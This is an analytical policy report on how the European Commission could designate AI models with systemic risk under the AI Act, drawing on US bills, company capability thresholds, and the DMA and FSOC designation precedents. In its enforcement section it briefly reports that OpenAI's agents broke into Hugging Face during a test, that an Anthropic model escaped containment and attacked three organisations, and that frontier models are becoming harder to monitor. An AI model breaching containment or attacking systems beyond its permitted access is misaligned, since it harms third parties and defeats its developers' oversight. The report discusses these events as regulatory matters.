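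According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the July version would give a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security 180 days to make certain rules, including minimum requirements for safety frameworks and a licensing system for independent organisations that would check developers' work. Under the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a developer's precautions are acceptable if they ensure that a frontier model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This judgement about risk applies only to models already in scope.

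Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the second proposal, the MONITOR Act, on 3 December 2026. A press release carried by Targeted News Service described its subject as the "most advanced" and "most dangerous" AI development. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the third, the SAFE AI Act, in November. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the act as covering "frontier models" but does not define them.

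Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, concentrate on what the regulator could do once a model is covered:

| Proposal | Main control over a covered model | Who tests it | Stated basis for coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | No binding federal safety standards, but power to block dangerous models | Independent organisations | Frontier models, with duties varying by developer size in the July version |
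| MONITOR Act | Approval required before release | Independent organisations | The most advanced AI models |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government safety standards and power to block release | Government evaluators inside companies | Frontier models |

Developers cannot apply a phrase such as "the most advanced models" until it is turned into a specific threshold. The choice of threshold matters most for MONITOR, because a developer has to know before release whether it needs approval. A threshold based on test results would have to allow time for the tests, whereas a compute threshold would give a clear answer before training began.

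SAFE would also give the Commerce Secretary emergency power to stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger. Regulators could also make developers set and obey limits on how fast their models' capabilities, or the resources used to develop them, grow. A limit on capability growth needs a measure that works equally well at the start and end of the period, which rules out saturated benchmarks. METR's time horizon is a more plausible measure, though its estimates for individual models are uncertain enough that small violations would be hard to prove.

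The evaluators would test models before companies used them internally, as well as before release. The European Commission, by contrast, generally cannot designate a model that a company uses only in its own laboratory. But most of SAFE's measures would not take effect until 18 months after the law passed. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay SAFE's biggest problem.

At least one other bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), refers to designation. Its main section begins with a provision headed "Designation of covered models". The bill would require developers to report incidents to the Commerce Department, which is a much lighter duty than the EU's four, so a mistaken designation would do less harm.

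### The companies' own thresholds

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind set capability thresholds for their own models years before any government did. A model that reaches a threshold needs stronger safeguards. The table gives an example from each company's policy as it stood in 2025.

| Company | A threshold for stronger safeguards | Evidence | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use CBRN weapons | Comparison with earlier models, then detailed tests and trials with people | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
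| OpenAI | Removing bottlenecks to cyberattacks, for example by "automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets" | Automated tests, then closer examination by experts | Company leaders, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group |
| Google DeepMind | The ability to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts", causing severe harm | Early-warning tests, with an alert level set below the threshold | Internal governance bodies |

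These thresholds describe harm someone could do with the model, which the JRC's general capability score leaves out. They are also fixed, so a model that reaches one this year still counts next year, even if a competitor releases a better model.

However, none of the thresholds is a test score, so someone has to decide how much help is "significant" and which targets are "reasonably hardened". The companies do this with easier tests that serve as proxies for the real danger. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, a new model needed a full assessment only if it was notably more capable than the last model to have had one. One sign of this was a fourfold increase in effective compute, and another was six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. Even a capability-based policy therefore included something close to a compute threshold for triggering full assessments.

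Google DeepMind's alert level similarly leaves a margin so that the company can prepare safeguards before a model becomes dangerous. The Commission could apply the same idea to designation by beginning an inquiry when a model comes within some distance of the reference score. This would give it more time to act before the model reached the frontier. The score could also be less precise if the only consequence were another test.

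A weakness of company policies is that each company judges its own product and can rewrite the rules. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it, subject to conditions, to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026 and dropped an earlier promise not to train more capable models unless adequate safeguards were ready. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow their frameworks but doesn't stop them from choosing a high threshold.

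Company findings could still help the Commission. A provider that reported its model had reached a dangerous capability threshold would struggle to argue later that the model's capabilities were unremarkable. But these three companies' leading models took so much compute to train that the EU presumption probably covers them anyway. The Commission most needs this evidence from developers of smaller models, who have the least reason to produce it because a published finding might lead to designation.

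### Claude Opus 4 and the burden of proof

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under its ASL-3 standard, the stricter safeguards that its policy required for a model past the weapons threshold above. The company said it could not rule out that the model was past this threshold, though it had not concluded that the model was. It had ruled this out for every earlier model.

In one test, participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also used Opus 4 scored 63%. The ratio of the two scores, about 2.5, measures how much the model helped, which researchers call uplift. The model helped considerably with the written plan, but the result was hard to interpret because a plan is only one part of an attack and the small trial left a wide margin of error.

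Under the stricter standard, Anthropic added classifiers, separate models that check questions and answers as they are produced and block those about making such weapons. It also strengthened protection against theft of the model's parameters, for example by limiting how fast data could leave its systems and requiring two people to approve certain kinds of access.

Under this approach, uncertainty leads to more protection, but in a designation under the AI Act it leads to less, because the Commission has the burden of proof and a trial like Anthropic's might not meet it.

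Regulators could not sensibly apply Anthropic's rule to every model. Proving that a model lacks a capability is expensive, and a small developer with no biologists might never manage it. The rule works better if regulators first narrow the set of models. The Commission could, for instance, ask for such proof only from providers whose models scored near the frontier. But the present Act doesn't let the Commission designate a model merely because its provider failed to produce that proof.

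### From acceptable risk to a capability threshold

*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), by Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, recommends that companies set risk thresholds, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. A risk threshold is a direct limit on how much additional harm is acceptable, such as a maximum percentage-point increase in the chance that criminals use a model to cause a certain amount of damage.

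A simplified example shows how the two connect. Suppose n people try to carry out a certain kind of attack each year, each with a chance of success p₀ without AI and p₁ with it. The expected number of additional attacks a year is

ΔR = n × (p₁ − p₀)

Suppose society will accept no more than 0.05 additional attacks a year, or one every 20 years, and that p₀ is 0.1%. If 50 people try each year, p₁ can be no higher than 0.2%, so the model may at most double the chance of success. If only five people try, p₁ can be as high as 1.1%, which is 11 times the original chance. The limit on the model's capability therefore changes by a factor of more than five depending on how many people try, which nobody knows and which is not a property of the model.

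An uplift of 2.5 would be unacceptable in the first case and well within the limit in the second. (The scores in Anthropic's trial were not chances of success, so its result can't be put directly into the formula.)

The main advantage of starting from risk is that people can challenge the choice of threshold. Someone who thinks a company is too lenient can dispute the number of attempts, the baseline or the amount of harm it accepts, instead of debating what "significantly" means. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung also argue that regulators should ultimately decide how much risk the public bears. Companies that profit from a model bear only part of the harm it causes.

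They would not use such estimates directly to decide whether to release a model, mainly because the estimates are unreliable. In the example, there are too few attacks of the most serious kinds to estimate the baseline well, and a precise-looking figure could be a guess. Still, even a rough range might show that a proposed threshold is far too high or too low.

Capability thresholds also have the disadvantage of coming late, so Heim and Koessler prefer compute as the first filter. They would allow precautions based on compute as long as a developer could remove them if later tests showed they were unnecessary. This combination would work well for large models, but it would miss an efficient model below the compute filter unless a regulator had another reason to test it.

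### Regulating the developer

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan suggested placing the main duties on a small number of large AI developers as companies, instead of on particular models. The trigger could be how much a company spends on AI research and development. Ordinary firms and universities would be exempt even if a model they had fine-tuned performed very well.

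Their strongest argument is that many of the risks depend on what a company does, not on the properties of one finished model. A company may use an unreleased model for its own research, or protect its research secrets poorly. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before the question of placing them on the market arose. A rule for the company could cover its security, testing and internal use together. It would also still apply when the company replaced a model, so the regulator would not need to make a new decision for each release.

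Spending, like compute, is easy to audit and visible before a model exists. A spending threshold also avoids some disputes over how to count post-training, synthetic data and distillation, since a company pays for all of them from the same budget. Regulators already supervise banks at the company level, without approving each loan.

The main objection is that the approach protects least against capable models from smaller developers. DeepSeek reported that the final training run for DeepSeek-V3 cost about $5.6 million. That figure excluded research, earlier experiments and chip purchases, so the company's total spending was certainly higher, but an annual threshold high enough to include only the largest American developers might still have missed DeepSeek. A company could also avoid a spending threshold by dividing its work among several firms, unless the law counted affiliates' spending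 together, as SB 53 does for revenue.

Revenue is a weaker measure than spending. A June 2026 federal draft that FPF examined would have covered even ordinary frontier developers only if they had more than $50 million in revenue. A laboratory that had raised billions from investors but had nothing to sell yet would have been exempt, however powerful its models.

The EU could not adopt this approach through designation, because Article 51 classifies models and none of the seven criteria in Annex XIII concerns the provider's size or spending. The Commission could prioritize models from major developers for investigation, but this would again direct attention away from the unexpected ones.

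### Technology-neutral tests

The Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank, published a wider critique of the EU's compute thresholds in November 2025. In *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) argue that the law should not depend on one way of building AI. Compute thresholds are based on the assumption that developers will keep making models more capable mainly by training larger ones. When developers turn to distillation, better data or reinforcement learning instead, the law treats similar models differently because of how they were made.

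Distillation is the clearest example, because a smaller model may inherit the risks of a larger one while falling below the threshold. As Meyers and colleagues read the Commission's guidelines, the smaller model counts as part of the original model's life cycle if the original provider makes it or has it made, but not if another company makes it independently. Two equally capable models could therefore have different legal status because different companies trained them. Meyers and colleagues also object that a numerical proxy diverts effort from the actual risk, since companies and regulators spend time calculating FLOP and arguing about what to include.

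Some researchers suggest the number of users as a simple alternative. They consider it easier to measure than compute and much harder to manipulate. It does not depend on how a model works, and it reflects how many people a fault could affect. A popular model would qualify whether its developer trained it from scratch, distilled it or built it by combining several others.

This is a good argument for using reach alongside compute, but a poor one for replacing compute with it. If a model could help one group carry out a cyberattack, the danger depends little on how many people the model reaches. Counting users is also harder than Meyers and colleagues suggest, as Röttger and colleagues' reporting scheme shows.

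Amazon and Microsoft, among others, supported CERRE's project, although the report states that its sponsors bear no responsibility for the contents. Both companies have an interest in how the EU classifies models, but a test based on the number of users would hardly favour them, since their products reach very many people.

In their stronger proposal, Meyers and colleagues expect the AI Office to specify the other criteria as it gains experience and to rely more on a fuller assessment of each model. They accept that the compute threshold was useful at the start because it produced an initial list of models without long arguments over those criteria. EU merger control needs simple thresholds because companies across the economy propose many mergers. Only a few companies make models that might pose systemic risk, so the Office should be able to examine each model individually.

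Whether a specialised office could fully assess every candidate model depends on how many there are. Erben and colleagues' projections for the number of models above 10^25 FLOP ranged from 25 to 2,007, and candidates below that threshold would add to the total. An office could reasonably carry out 25 full assessments, but with 2,000 candidates it would need a quick way to choose which to assess. Compute would be the easiest filter to use, but it would again miss the efficient models that the fuller assessment was meant to find.

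## Two earlier uses of discretionary designation: Apple's iPadOS and MetLife

Two older laws give regulators a power much like the one in Article 51(1)(b) of the AI Act. The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets numerical thresholds for dominant online platforms, but the Commission can also designate a service that falls below them, as it did in 2024 with iPadOS, Apple's operating system for tablets. In the United States, the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) can put a non-bank financial company under stricter supervision if its failure could threaten the whole financial system. The law that created FSOC sets no threshold. FSOC designated four companies, and none of those designations remained in force by the end of 2018.

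### The DMA's thresholds and its qualitative test

A company is a "gatekeeper" under the DMA if it meets three conditions for a core platform service, such as an app store, search engine or operating system. The law presumes that it meets them once it reaches certain numerical thresholds.

| Condition | Figures that create the presumption |
|---|---|
| Significant impact on the internal market | EU turnover of €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or a market value of €75 billion in the last year, with the service offered in at least three member states |
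| Important gateway for businesses to reach end users | 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU |
| Entrenched and durable position, now or in the near future | Both user figures reached in each of the last three years |

Article 3(8) requires the Commission to designate even a company that misses any of these figures if a market investigation shows that it meets all three conditions. A summary of the iPadOS decision, the European Commission's *Streszczenie decyzji Komisji z dnia 29 kwietnia 2024 r* (2024), lists seven elements the Commission may consider. They are the company's size, user numbers, network effects and data advantages, economies of scale, users' dependence on the service, corporate structure, and other structural features.

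The AI Act similarly combines a numerical threshold that triggers a presumption with seven unweighted criteria for other cases. But the Commission has a clearer idea of what it must show under the DMA, because the DMA's elements help to prove three stated conditions, whereas Annex XIII's criteria help to prove only that a model is "equivalent" to the most advanced ones.

### How the Commission designated iPadOS

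In July 2023 Apple notified the European Commission that its App Store, its phone operating system iOS, its browser Safari and its messaging service iMessage met the DMA's thresholds. It said iPadOS was also a core platform service but did not meet them. The *Commission decision opening a market investigation* (2023) explains that iPadOS had enough business users but fewer than 45 million monthly end users in the EU in 2021. The Commission removed the exact number of end users from the public version. On 5 September 2023 it designated Apple for iOS, Safari and the App Store and opened an investigation of iPadOS.

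iPadOS had too few end users to meet the threshold, but other evidence supported designating it. According to the European Commission (2024), it had about 110,000 business users, eleven times the threshold for that group, and its number of end users was close to the threshold and likely to rise. Apple's other devices and services discouraged tablet owners from switching. Developers depended on iPadOS because its users were willing to pay and because it was important for some products, such as games. iPadOS had also been one of the two leading tablet systems in the EU for more than ten years.

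The Commission sent Apple its preliminary findings on 13 December 2023, 99 days after opening its investigation. Apple inspected the file and replied in January, and the Commission designated iPadOS on 29 April 2024. The investigation took 237 days. The Commission's target is 12 months, which it only has to "endeavour" to meet (Out-Law, 2024). Apple then had six months to comply, so the duties applied nearly 14 months after the investigation opened.

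Those duties included allowing other app stores and letting users choose their default browser, according to the European Commission's *Apple’s operating system iPadOS must comply with all relevant obligations* (2024). Apple had already made similar changes to iOS. *Apple agrees to open iPadOS to third-party app stores in EU* reported that the company would not fight the decision, and the Commission's later list of Apple's court cases over designation includes none about iPadOS. The case shows that the Commission can act fairly quickly, but no court has examined whether its evidence was good enough.

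### The record since iPadOS

At the end of 2025 the DMA covered 23 services from seven companies, according to the European Commission's *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026). Only iPadOS had been designated on qualitative grounds. The Commission has used its judgement more often to leave services out. In February 2026 it decided that Apple Ads and Apple Maps were not important gateways, even though both had met the thresholds. It had earlier decided the same about Microsoft's browser, Edge, and Opera, a rival browser company, is challenging that decision in court. Companies have good reason to request these exemptions, whereas the Commission has to start a qualitative investigation itself.

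The European Commission opened two more investigations in November 2025, into Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft's Azure, the two largest cloud computing services in the EU. In June 2026 it announced its preliminary view that it should designate both (*Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services*, 2026). It cited their turnover, large investments, established customers and high switching costs, and the growing importance of their AI tools to customers choosing a cloud service. Reaching that view took 219 days, more than twice as long as for iPadOS.

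The cloud cases are harder because neither service reaches either user threshold. Manganelli (2026) argues in *Gatekeepers in the Cloud* that the DMA is designed for platforms that connect businesses with consumers. A cloud company sells computing to businesses, which build their own services on it. Someone who watches a film on a website hosted by AWS may never deal with AWS directly. An AI model's users are hard to count for the same reason when they reach it through another company's app.

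*Clouded Judgment* (2026), from the US think tank ICLE, objects that the Commission has confused being large with being a gateway and has to prove each condition separately. AWS has argued that the EU's Data Act already regulates cloud services and that further rules could deter investment, according to *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (Stan, 2026), which also reported that the final decision was in draft and might be delayed. The 12-month target passed on 18 November, and on 6 December 2026 the Commission had still not confirmed the designations, according to *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA* (Pritchard, 2026).

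An efficient AI model would probably be more like the cloud services than iPadOS. Training DeepSeek-V3 took only about a third of the threshold compute. To designate it, the Commission would have to show that compute was the wrong measure for that model, because it could not argue that the model had narrowly missed the threshold.

### FSOC's four designations

Congress created FSOC in 2010, after a financial crisis in which the US government rescued the insurer AIG to protect the many companies that had dealings with it. The Treasury Secretary chairs the council, and most of its ten voting members head federal financial regulators. By a two-thirds vote that includes the chair, FSOC can place a company under the Federal Reserve's supervision if either "material financial distress" at the company or the company's size, activities or connections could threaten US financial stability.

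The law lists ten factors, such as debt and links to other large firms, and adds any other "risk-related" factors that FSOC considers appropriate. Under its 2012 guidance, FSOC looked more closely at companies that had at least $50 billion in assets and met one of five other tests, such as $20 billion in debt. These figures were only a first screen and did not create a presumption in favor of designation.

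| Company | Designated | Designation ended | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIG | July 2013 | September 2017 | FSOC vote |
| GE Capital | July 2013 | June 2016 | FSOC vote, after the company sold much of its business |
| Prudential | September 2013 | October 2018 | FSOC vote |
| MetLife | December 2014 | March 2016 | Court ruling |

AIG and GE Capital did not contest their designations. Prudential objected at a hearing before FSOC but did not go to court. By the time FSOC removed GE Capital's designation, the company had cut its assets by more than half and relied much less on short-term borrowing, so the removal is arguably a success for the policy. AIG had also become much smaller since the crisis. Prudential had not shrunk in the same way, and the removal of its designation owed more to a change in how FSOC judged the risk.

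MetLife, then the largest US life insurer, sued. FSOC had argued that MetLife's failure could harm the companies exposed to it and force it to sell assets quickly, which would push down prices. According to Hughes Hubbard's *Risk Is in the Eye of the Beholder*, FSOC also found that existing regulation would not prevent these effects and that MetLife would be hard to wind up because of its complexity.

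### Why MetLife won

US courts can overturn an FSOC designation only if it is "arbitrary and capricious", a standard that usually favours the regulator. Judge Rosemary Collyer (2016) nevertheless ruled for MetLife on 30 March 2016 in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*. She accepted that the company was eligible for designation but found serious faults in how FSOC had reached its decision.

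One was that FSOC had not followed its own guidance, under which it would assess a company's vulnerability to distress. FSOC instead assumed that MetLife was already in distress and considered only the consequences. An agency can change its policy, but it has to acknowledge and explain the change, and FSOC denied that it had changed anything. It had also added up what other firms stood to lose without estimating their likely losses. Simpson Thacher (2016) identifies the assumption of distress and the failure to quantify the harm as central to the ruling.

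The judge also faulted FSOC for ignoring what designation would cost MetLife. FSOC had argued that the cost was irrelevant to whether MetLife's distress could threaten the financial system. Dechert's *MetLife Opinion Turns the Tables on FSOC* explains that the court drew on a Supreme Court case about pollution rules to conclude that FSOC could not know whether designation would do more harm than good unless it considered costs.

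Likelihood and cost are closely connected. If p is the yearly chance that a company fails, r the share of that chance which supervision removes, and L the damage from a failure, then

expected yearly benefit = p × r × L

Suppose a failure would cause $500 billion in damage and supervision makes it a tenth less likely. If the annual chance of failure without supervision is 0.5%, the benefit of supervision is $250 million a year. If the chance is 0.05%, the benefit is $25 million. A designation that costs $100 million a year is worthwhile in the first case but not in the second, and nobody can measure the chance of such a rare event precisely enough to tell which case applies.

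The ruling is most persuasive in faulting regulators for departing from their own guidance. Hal Scott, a Harvard law professor, argued in The Washington Times (2016) that agencies would be entirely unpredictable if they could disregard their own rules. The ruling is less persuasive as a general requirement to estimate the likelihood of a company's distress and the cost of designating it. The legal test is whether distress at a company "could" threaten the financial system, and the failures that matter most are often ones that regulators thought unlikely. Treasury Secretary Jack Lew objected at the time that the law did not require a cost-benefit analysis.

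The government appealed, but the Trump administration dropped the appeal in January 2018, before the appeals court ruled. A single trial judge's opinion was therefore the final court decision in the case, and it has since greatly influenced policy.

### Guidance that changes with the administration

In 2019, under the first Trump administration, FSOC adopted guidance consistent with the ruling. FSOC promised to assess the likelihood of distress and do a cost-benefit analysis before any designation. It also adopted an "activities-based approach", under which it first asks existing regulators to address a risky practice across the industry and designates a company only if that fails. Under President Biden, FSOC dropped these requirements in 2023. On 25 March 2026 it proposed to restore most of the 2019 version, according to Debevoise's *Back to the Future* (2026). Sullivan & Cromwell (2026)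 notes that the proposal is again consistent with the MetLife ruling on costs and the likelihood of distress.

The proposal, FSOC's *Authority to Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), also adds an "off-ramp". As ABA Banking Journal (2026) describes it, before deciding on designation, FSOC would identify steps that the company or its regulators could take to reduce the threat and give them time to act. Jonathan Gould, the Comptroller of the Currency, who regulates national banks, was among the officials who welcomed the proposal. He had worked on MetLife's challenge as a private lawyer, according to American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation*.

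FSOC has not designated another company under this power since MetLife, and new designations seem unlikely soon. At its September 2026 meeting, the council heard that the financial system remained resilient and discussed simplifying bank rules, according to *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026).

### Why the two cases ended differently

Apple had less to gain from a lawsuit than MetLife. It was already a gatekeeper and could extend changes it had made for the iPhone to the iPad. MetLife faced a new federal supervisor, and the Federal Reserve had not yet written the capital rules for insurers that would determine much of the cost of designation. Similarly, a company that already has another model above 10^25 FLOP would find a designation under the AI Act easiest to accept, because it would already have security measures and incident reporting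 in place. A company with no such model would have to set them up, which would give it a stronger reason to sue.

The two cases also relied on different kinds of evidence. Apple had to give the Commission its user numbers, and much of the rest of the case concerned facts about the market at the time. FSOC had plenty of information about MetLife's business, but it was trying to forecast a possible failure. More data about the company would not have settled how likely that failure was or how far the losses would spread.

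Both kinds of question arise under the AI Act. The AI Office can test whether a model currently performs as well as the most advanced ones, but it would have to predict whether the model will cause large-scale harm. The Commission's designations would therefore be easier to defend if they relied mainly on equivalent capabilities, as the plain wording of Article 51(1) allows. If the courts instead require the Commission to prove every element of systemic risk, its task will be much closer to FSOC's.

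The standard of review explains less of the difference between the two cases than one might expect, because courts in both the US and the EU tend to defer to regulators, and MetLife still won. The EU's General Court has upheld the Commission's designation of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, under the DMA, but ByteDance had reached the numerical thresholds. It is still unknown how much latitude the court would give the Commission to designate companies below them.

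Political support mattered at least as much. The Commission designated iPadOS when the DMA was new and the Commission's leaders were eager to use it. FSOC's members mostly change with the president, and a new administration dropped the MetLife appeal and removed the two remaining designations. The Commission is less exposed to sudden reversals because its members serve five-year terms and decide collectively. But it must still be willing to open a case, and France and Germany have already asked it to apply the AI Act's stricter rules to fewer models.

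### What carries over to the AI Act

| | DMA, Article 3(8) | FSOC | AI Act, Article 51(1)(b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the regulator designates | A company, for a particular service | A company | A model |
| Numerical presumption for other cases | Yes | No | Yes |
| Time limit | Target of 12 months | None for the whole evaluation | None |
| Review | On request, and at least every three years | At least once a year | On request, after at least six months |

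EU law, like the US law applied in MetLife, requires regulators to give reasons for departing from their published guidelines. If the Commission announced a benchmark score for designating models and then designated one that fell short of it, the provider could use the Commission's own method to challenge the designation. In any method it publishes, the Commission should therefore state from the start that the score is only one piece of evidence and explain what else could outweigh it.

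Cost could become an issue in Europe as well. Annex XIII does not mention the cost of designation, but EU measures must be proportionate, so a provider could argue that the duties are excessive for its model. The argument would be strongest for a popular model with ordinary abilities, because the duties fit it poorly. The Commission could answer that the legislature had already weighed the costs when it set fixed duties for the category.

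FSOC's off-ramp would suit a model that a provider runs on its own servers, because the provider could add safeguards or restrict access while the Commission waited. It would not suit an open-weight model, because the developer cannot change the copies that people have already downloaded, and a delay would only give the model more time to spread.

### Models are replaced faster than platforms or insurers

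MetLife dates from 1868, and iPadOS had been a leading tablet system for a decade, so neither was likely to become irrelevant during an investigation. But an AI model can fall behind within months. If the Commission had opened an investigation on the day DeepSeek-V3 came out in December 2024 and taken as long as it did with iPadOS, it would have decided in August 2025. By then the model would have fallen below the higher reference level that Hobbhahn and colleagues suggested in July.

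Court cases take even longer. Apple and Meta challenged their DMA designations in 2023 and were still waiting for judgment in May 2026. A challenge doesn't normally suspend a designation, so the provider of a designated model would have to comply in the meantime. But the model might be several generations old by the time the court ruled.

The DMA and FSOC avoid part of this problem because their designations apply to a service or a company. Apple's duties continue when it releases a new version of iPadOS. A designation under the AI Act would not carry over to a new model trained from scratch, even if that model replaced the old one in the same product.

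Removal can also be slow. In March 2024, Meta asked the European Commission to remove its Marketplace service from the DMA's list, after taking steps to exclude business users. The Commission agreed more than 13 months later, in April 2025, because Marketplace had fallen below 10,000 business users. An AI provider that waited the required six months and then faced a similar delay would carry the extra duties for more than a year and a half, even if hardly anyone still used its model.

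The Commission could save the most time before an investigation begins. Apple had sent in its figures two months before the iPadOS case opened, so the Commission knew on the opening day which threshold the service had missed and what other evidence was available. Providers below the AI Act's compute threshold have no similar duty to report. The AI Office could partly make up for this by testing promising new models as they are released, whether or not anyone has raised an alert.

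## The AI Office's first months of enforcement

The AI Office has had the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It has so far concentrated on the companies behind the most advanced models, which almost certainly exceed the compute threshold anyway. As of 6 December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have designated any model under Annex XIII. There also appears to be no public record of a qualified alert, or of the list of models with systemic risk that the Commission has to publish.

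An alert could exist without the public knowing about it. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which governs the scientific panel, lists what the panel's secretariat must publish. This includes opinions and recommendations, apart from confidential material, but not alerts. The absence of a published list of models has a more practical effect, because outsiders can't see which models the AI Office places in the systemic-risk category. That list should include models that crossed the compute threshold as well as any the Commission designated.

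### Questions to the largest developers

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the recipients included some developers of the "most advanced" models (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The Commission asked them how they prevent theft of their models, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules.

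In October the Commission sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents during the summer. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which relied on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

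The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* explains that the companies then had to describe every case in which a model breached containment, whether it affected the EU and what they had changed as a result. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies. Formal proceedings could open that month or in January, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

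It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents, because both happened during testing and the Act exempts research. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Legal experts have questioned whether the Act applies to internal research.

The cases concern how developers carry out their duties, so they will not settle how to use Annex XIII, but they give some idea of how quickly the AI Office acts. More than four months after OpenAI admitted the Hugging Face attack, the Commission had not opened proceedings. In a designation case, the Commission would probably start with less evidence and a less cooperative company.

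### A unit of about 40 people

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in late July. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a New York Times article from September that put the AI safety unit at about 40 staff. The two figures probably describe the same unit.

A rough calculation shows what a team of this size could do. Suppose each person works 44 weeks a year, half of that time goes to evaluations, and a full evaluation takes three people six weeks. The number of evaluations a year is then

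(36 × 44 × 0.5) / (3 × 6) = 44

Erben and colleagues' lowest projection was 25 models above the compute threshold. In that case the unit could evaluate all of them and another 19 below the threshold. Their highest projection was 2,007 models, which the unit would need more than 45 years to evaluate.

The AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing and evaluation, and METR already gives it technical assistance. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) also allows the European Commission to appoint independent experts to evaluate models, including members of the scientific panel, whom it can choose without an open call. The Commission must consider any contracts the experts have had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. This requirement protects the experts' independence, but it may count against some of the most experienced testers,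 who often work for those providers.

Some of the AI Office's methods are still at an early stage. The European Commission's *Call for participants* invites experts to a January 2027 workshop on "embedded evaluations", in which outside evaluators work inside a company for an extended period with access similar to an employee's. Such evaluations would suit OpenAI or Google, which develop their models in secret and have the staff to host evaluators. They would be much less useful for finding a capable model that a small foreign developer has just put online.

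Political support is uncertain too. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament from Commission President Ursula von der Leyen's party, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like, according to Uuk's newsletter of 6 October. The New York Times article reported that von der Leyen and her commissioners had not decided whether to step up regulation, given the possible economic and geopolitical harm. Designating a foreign company's model on untested criteria would be one of the Commission's more contentious options.

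### How the scientific panel adopts an alert

The Commission appointed the scientific panel on 1 June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair. The panel held a special meeting with Virkkunen on 9 October and its second regular meeting, its first in person, on 23 November. Members contributed questions for OpenAI and Anthropic. In November they were still deciding what to work on first in areas such as cyber risk, manipulation and loss of control.

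The panel's members can prepare a qualified alert at any time on their own initiative. *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), Springlex's copy of the relevant article of the panel's regulation, requires a simple majority of all members to adopt one. With 60 members, adoption takes 31 votes, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against. The panel sends the alert, with its reasons and supporting facts, to the AI Office through a secure online interface. The Commission then has no deadline for deciding whether to designate the model.

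Gathering the evidence may be harder than winning the vote. If three members ask, the chair can have the secretariat organise a hearing with companies, researchers or other interested parties, but the conclusions must be public. A task's rapporteur needs the support of a third of the panel (20 members) to request confidential information from a provider. The AI Office then decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate, and may refuse it. Because the Commission appoints the rapporteurs, it is unclear whether members working on their own alert could make such a request.

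Members also have less reason to start an alert than to wait for instructions, because the panel's regulation provides payment for tasks the AI Office requests but not for work members begin themselves. An expert who suspects that an obscure model has reached the frontier would have to test it, write up the case and persuade 30 colleagues, apparently without pay. Open-weight models are the easiest candidates for an alert because members can download them.

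Besides being able to issue alerts, the panel advises the AI Office on classifying models, according to the European Commission, so the AI Office could ask for its opinion on a particular model. Giving an opinion would be paid work and could be quicker than issuing an alert, but the AI Office would already need to have noticed the model.

### Access to models and interim measures

The July 2026 regulation on evaluations and fines lets the Commission request access to the source code, parameters and infrastructure of a model it has decided to evaluate, up to everything the provider's own employees can use. The Commission can also make the provider turn off logging of the testers' activity, which would help keep test questions secret.

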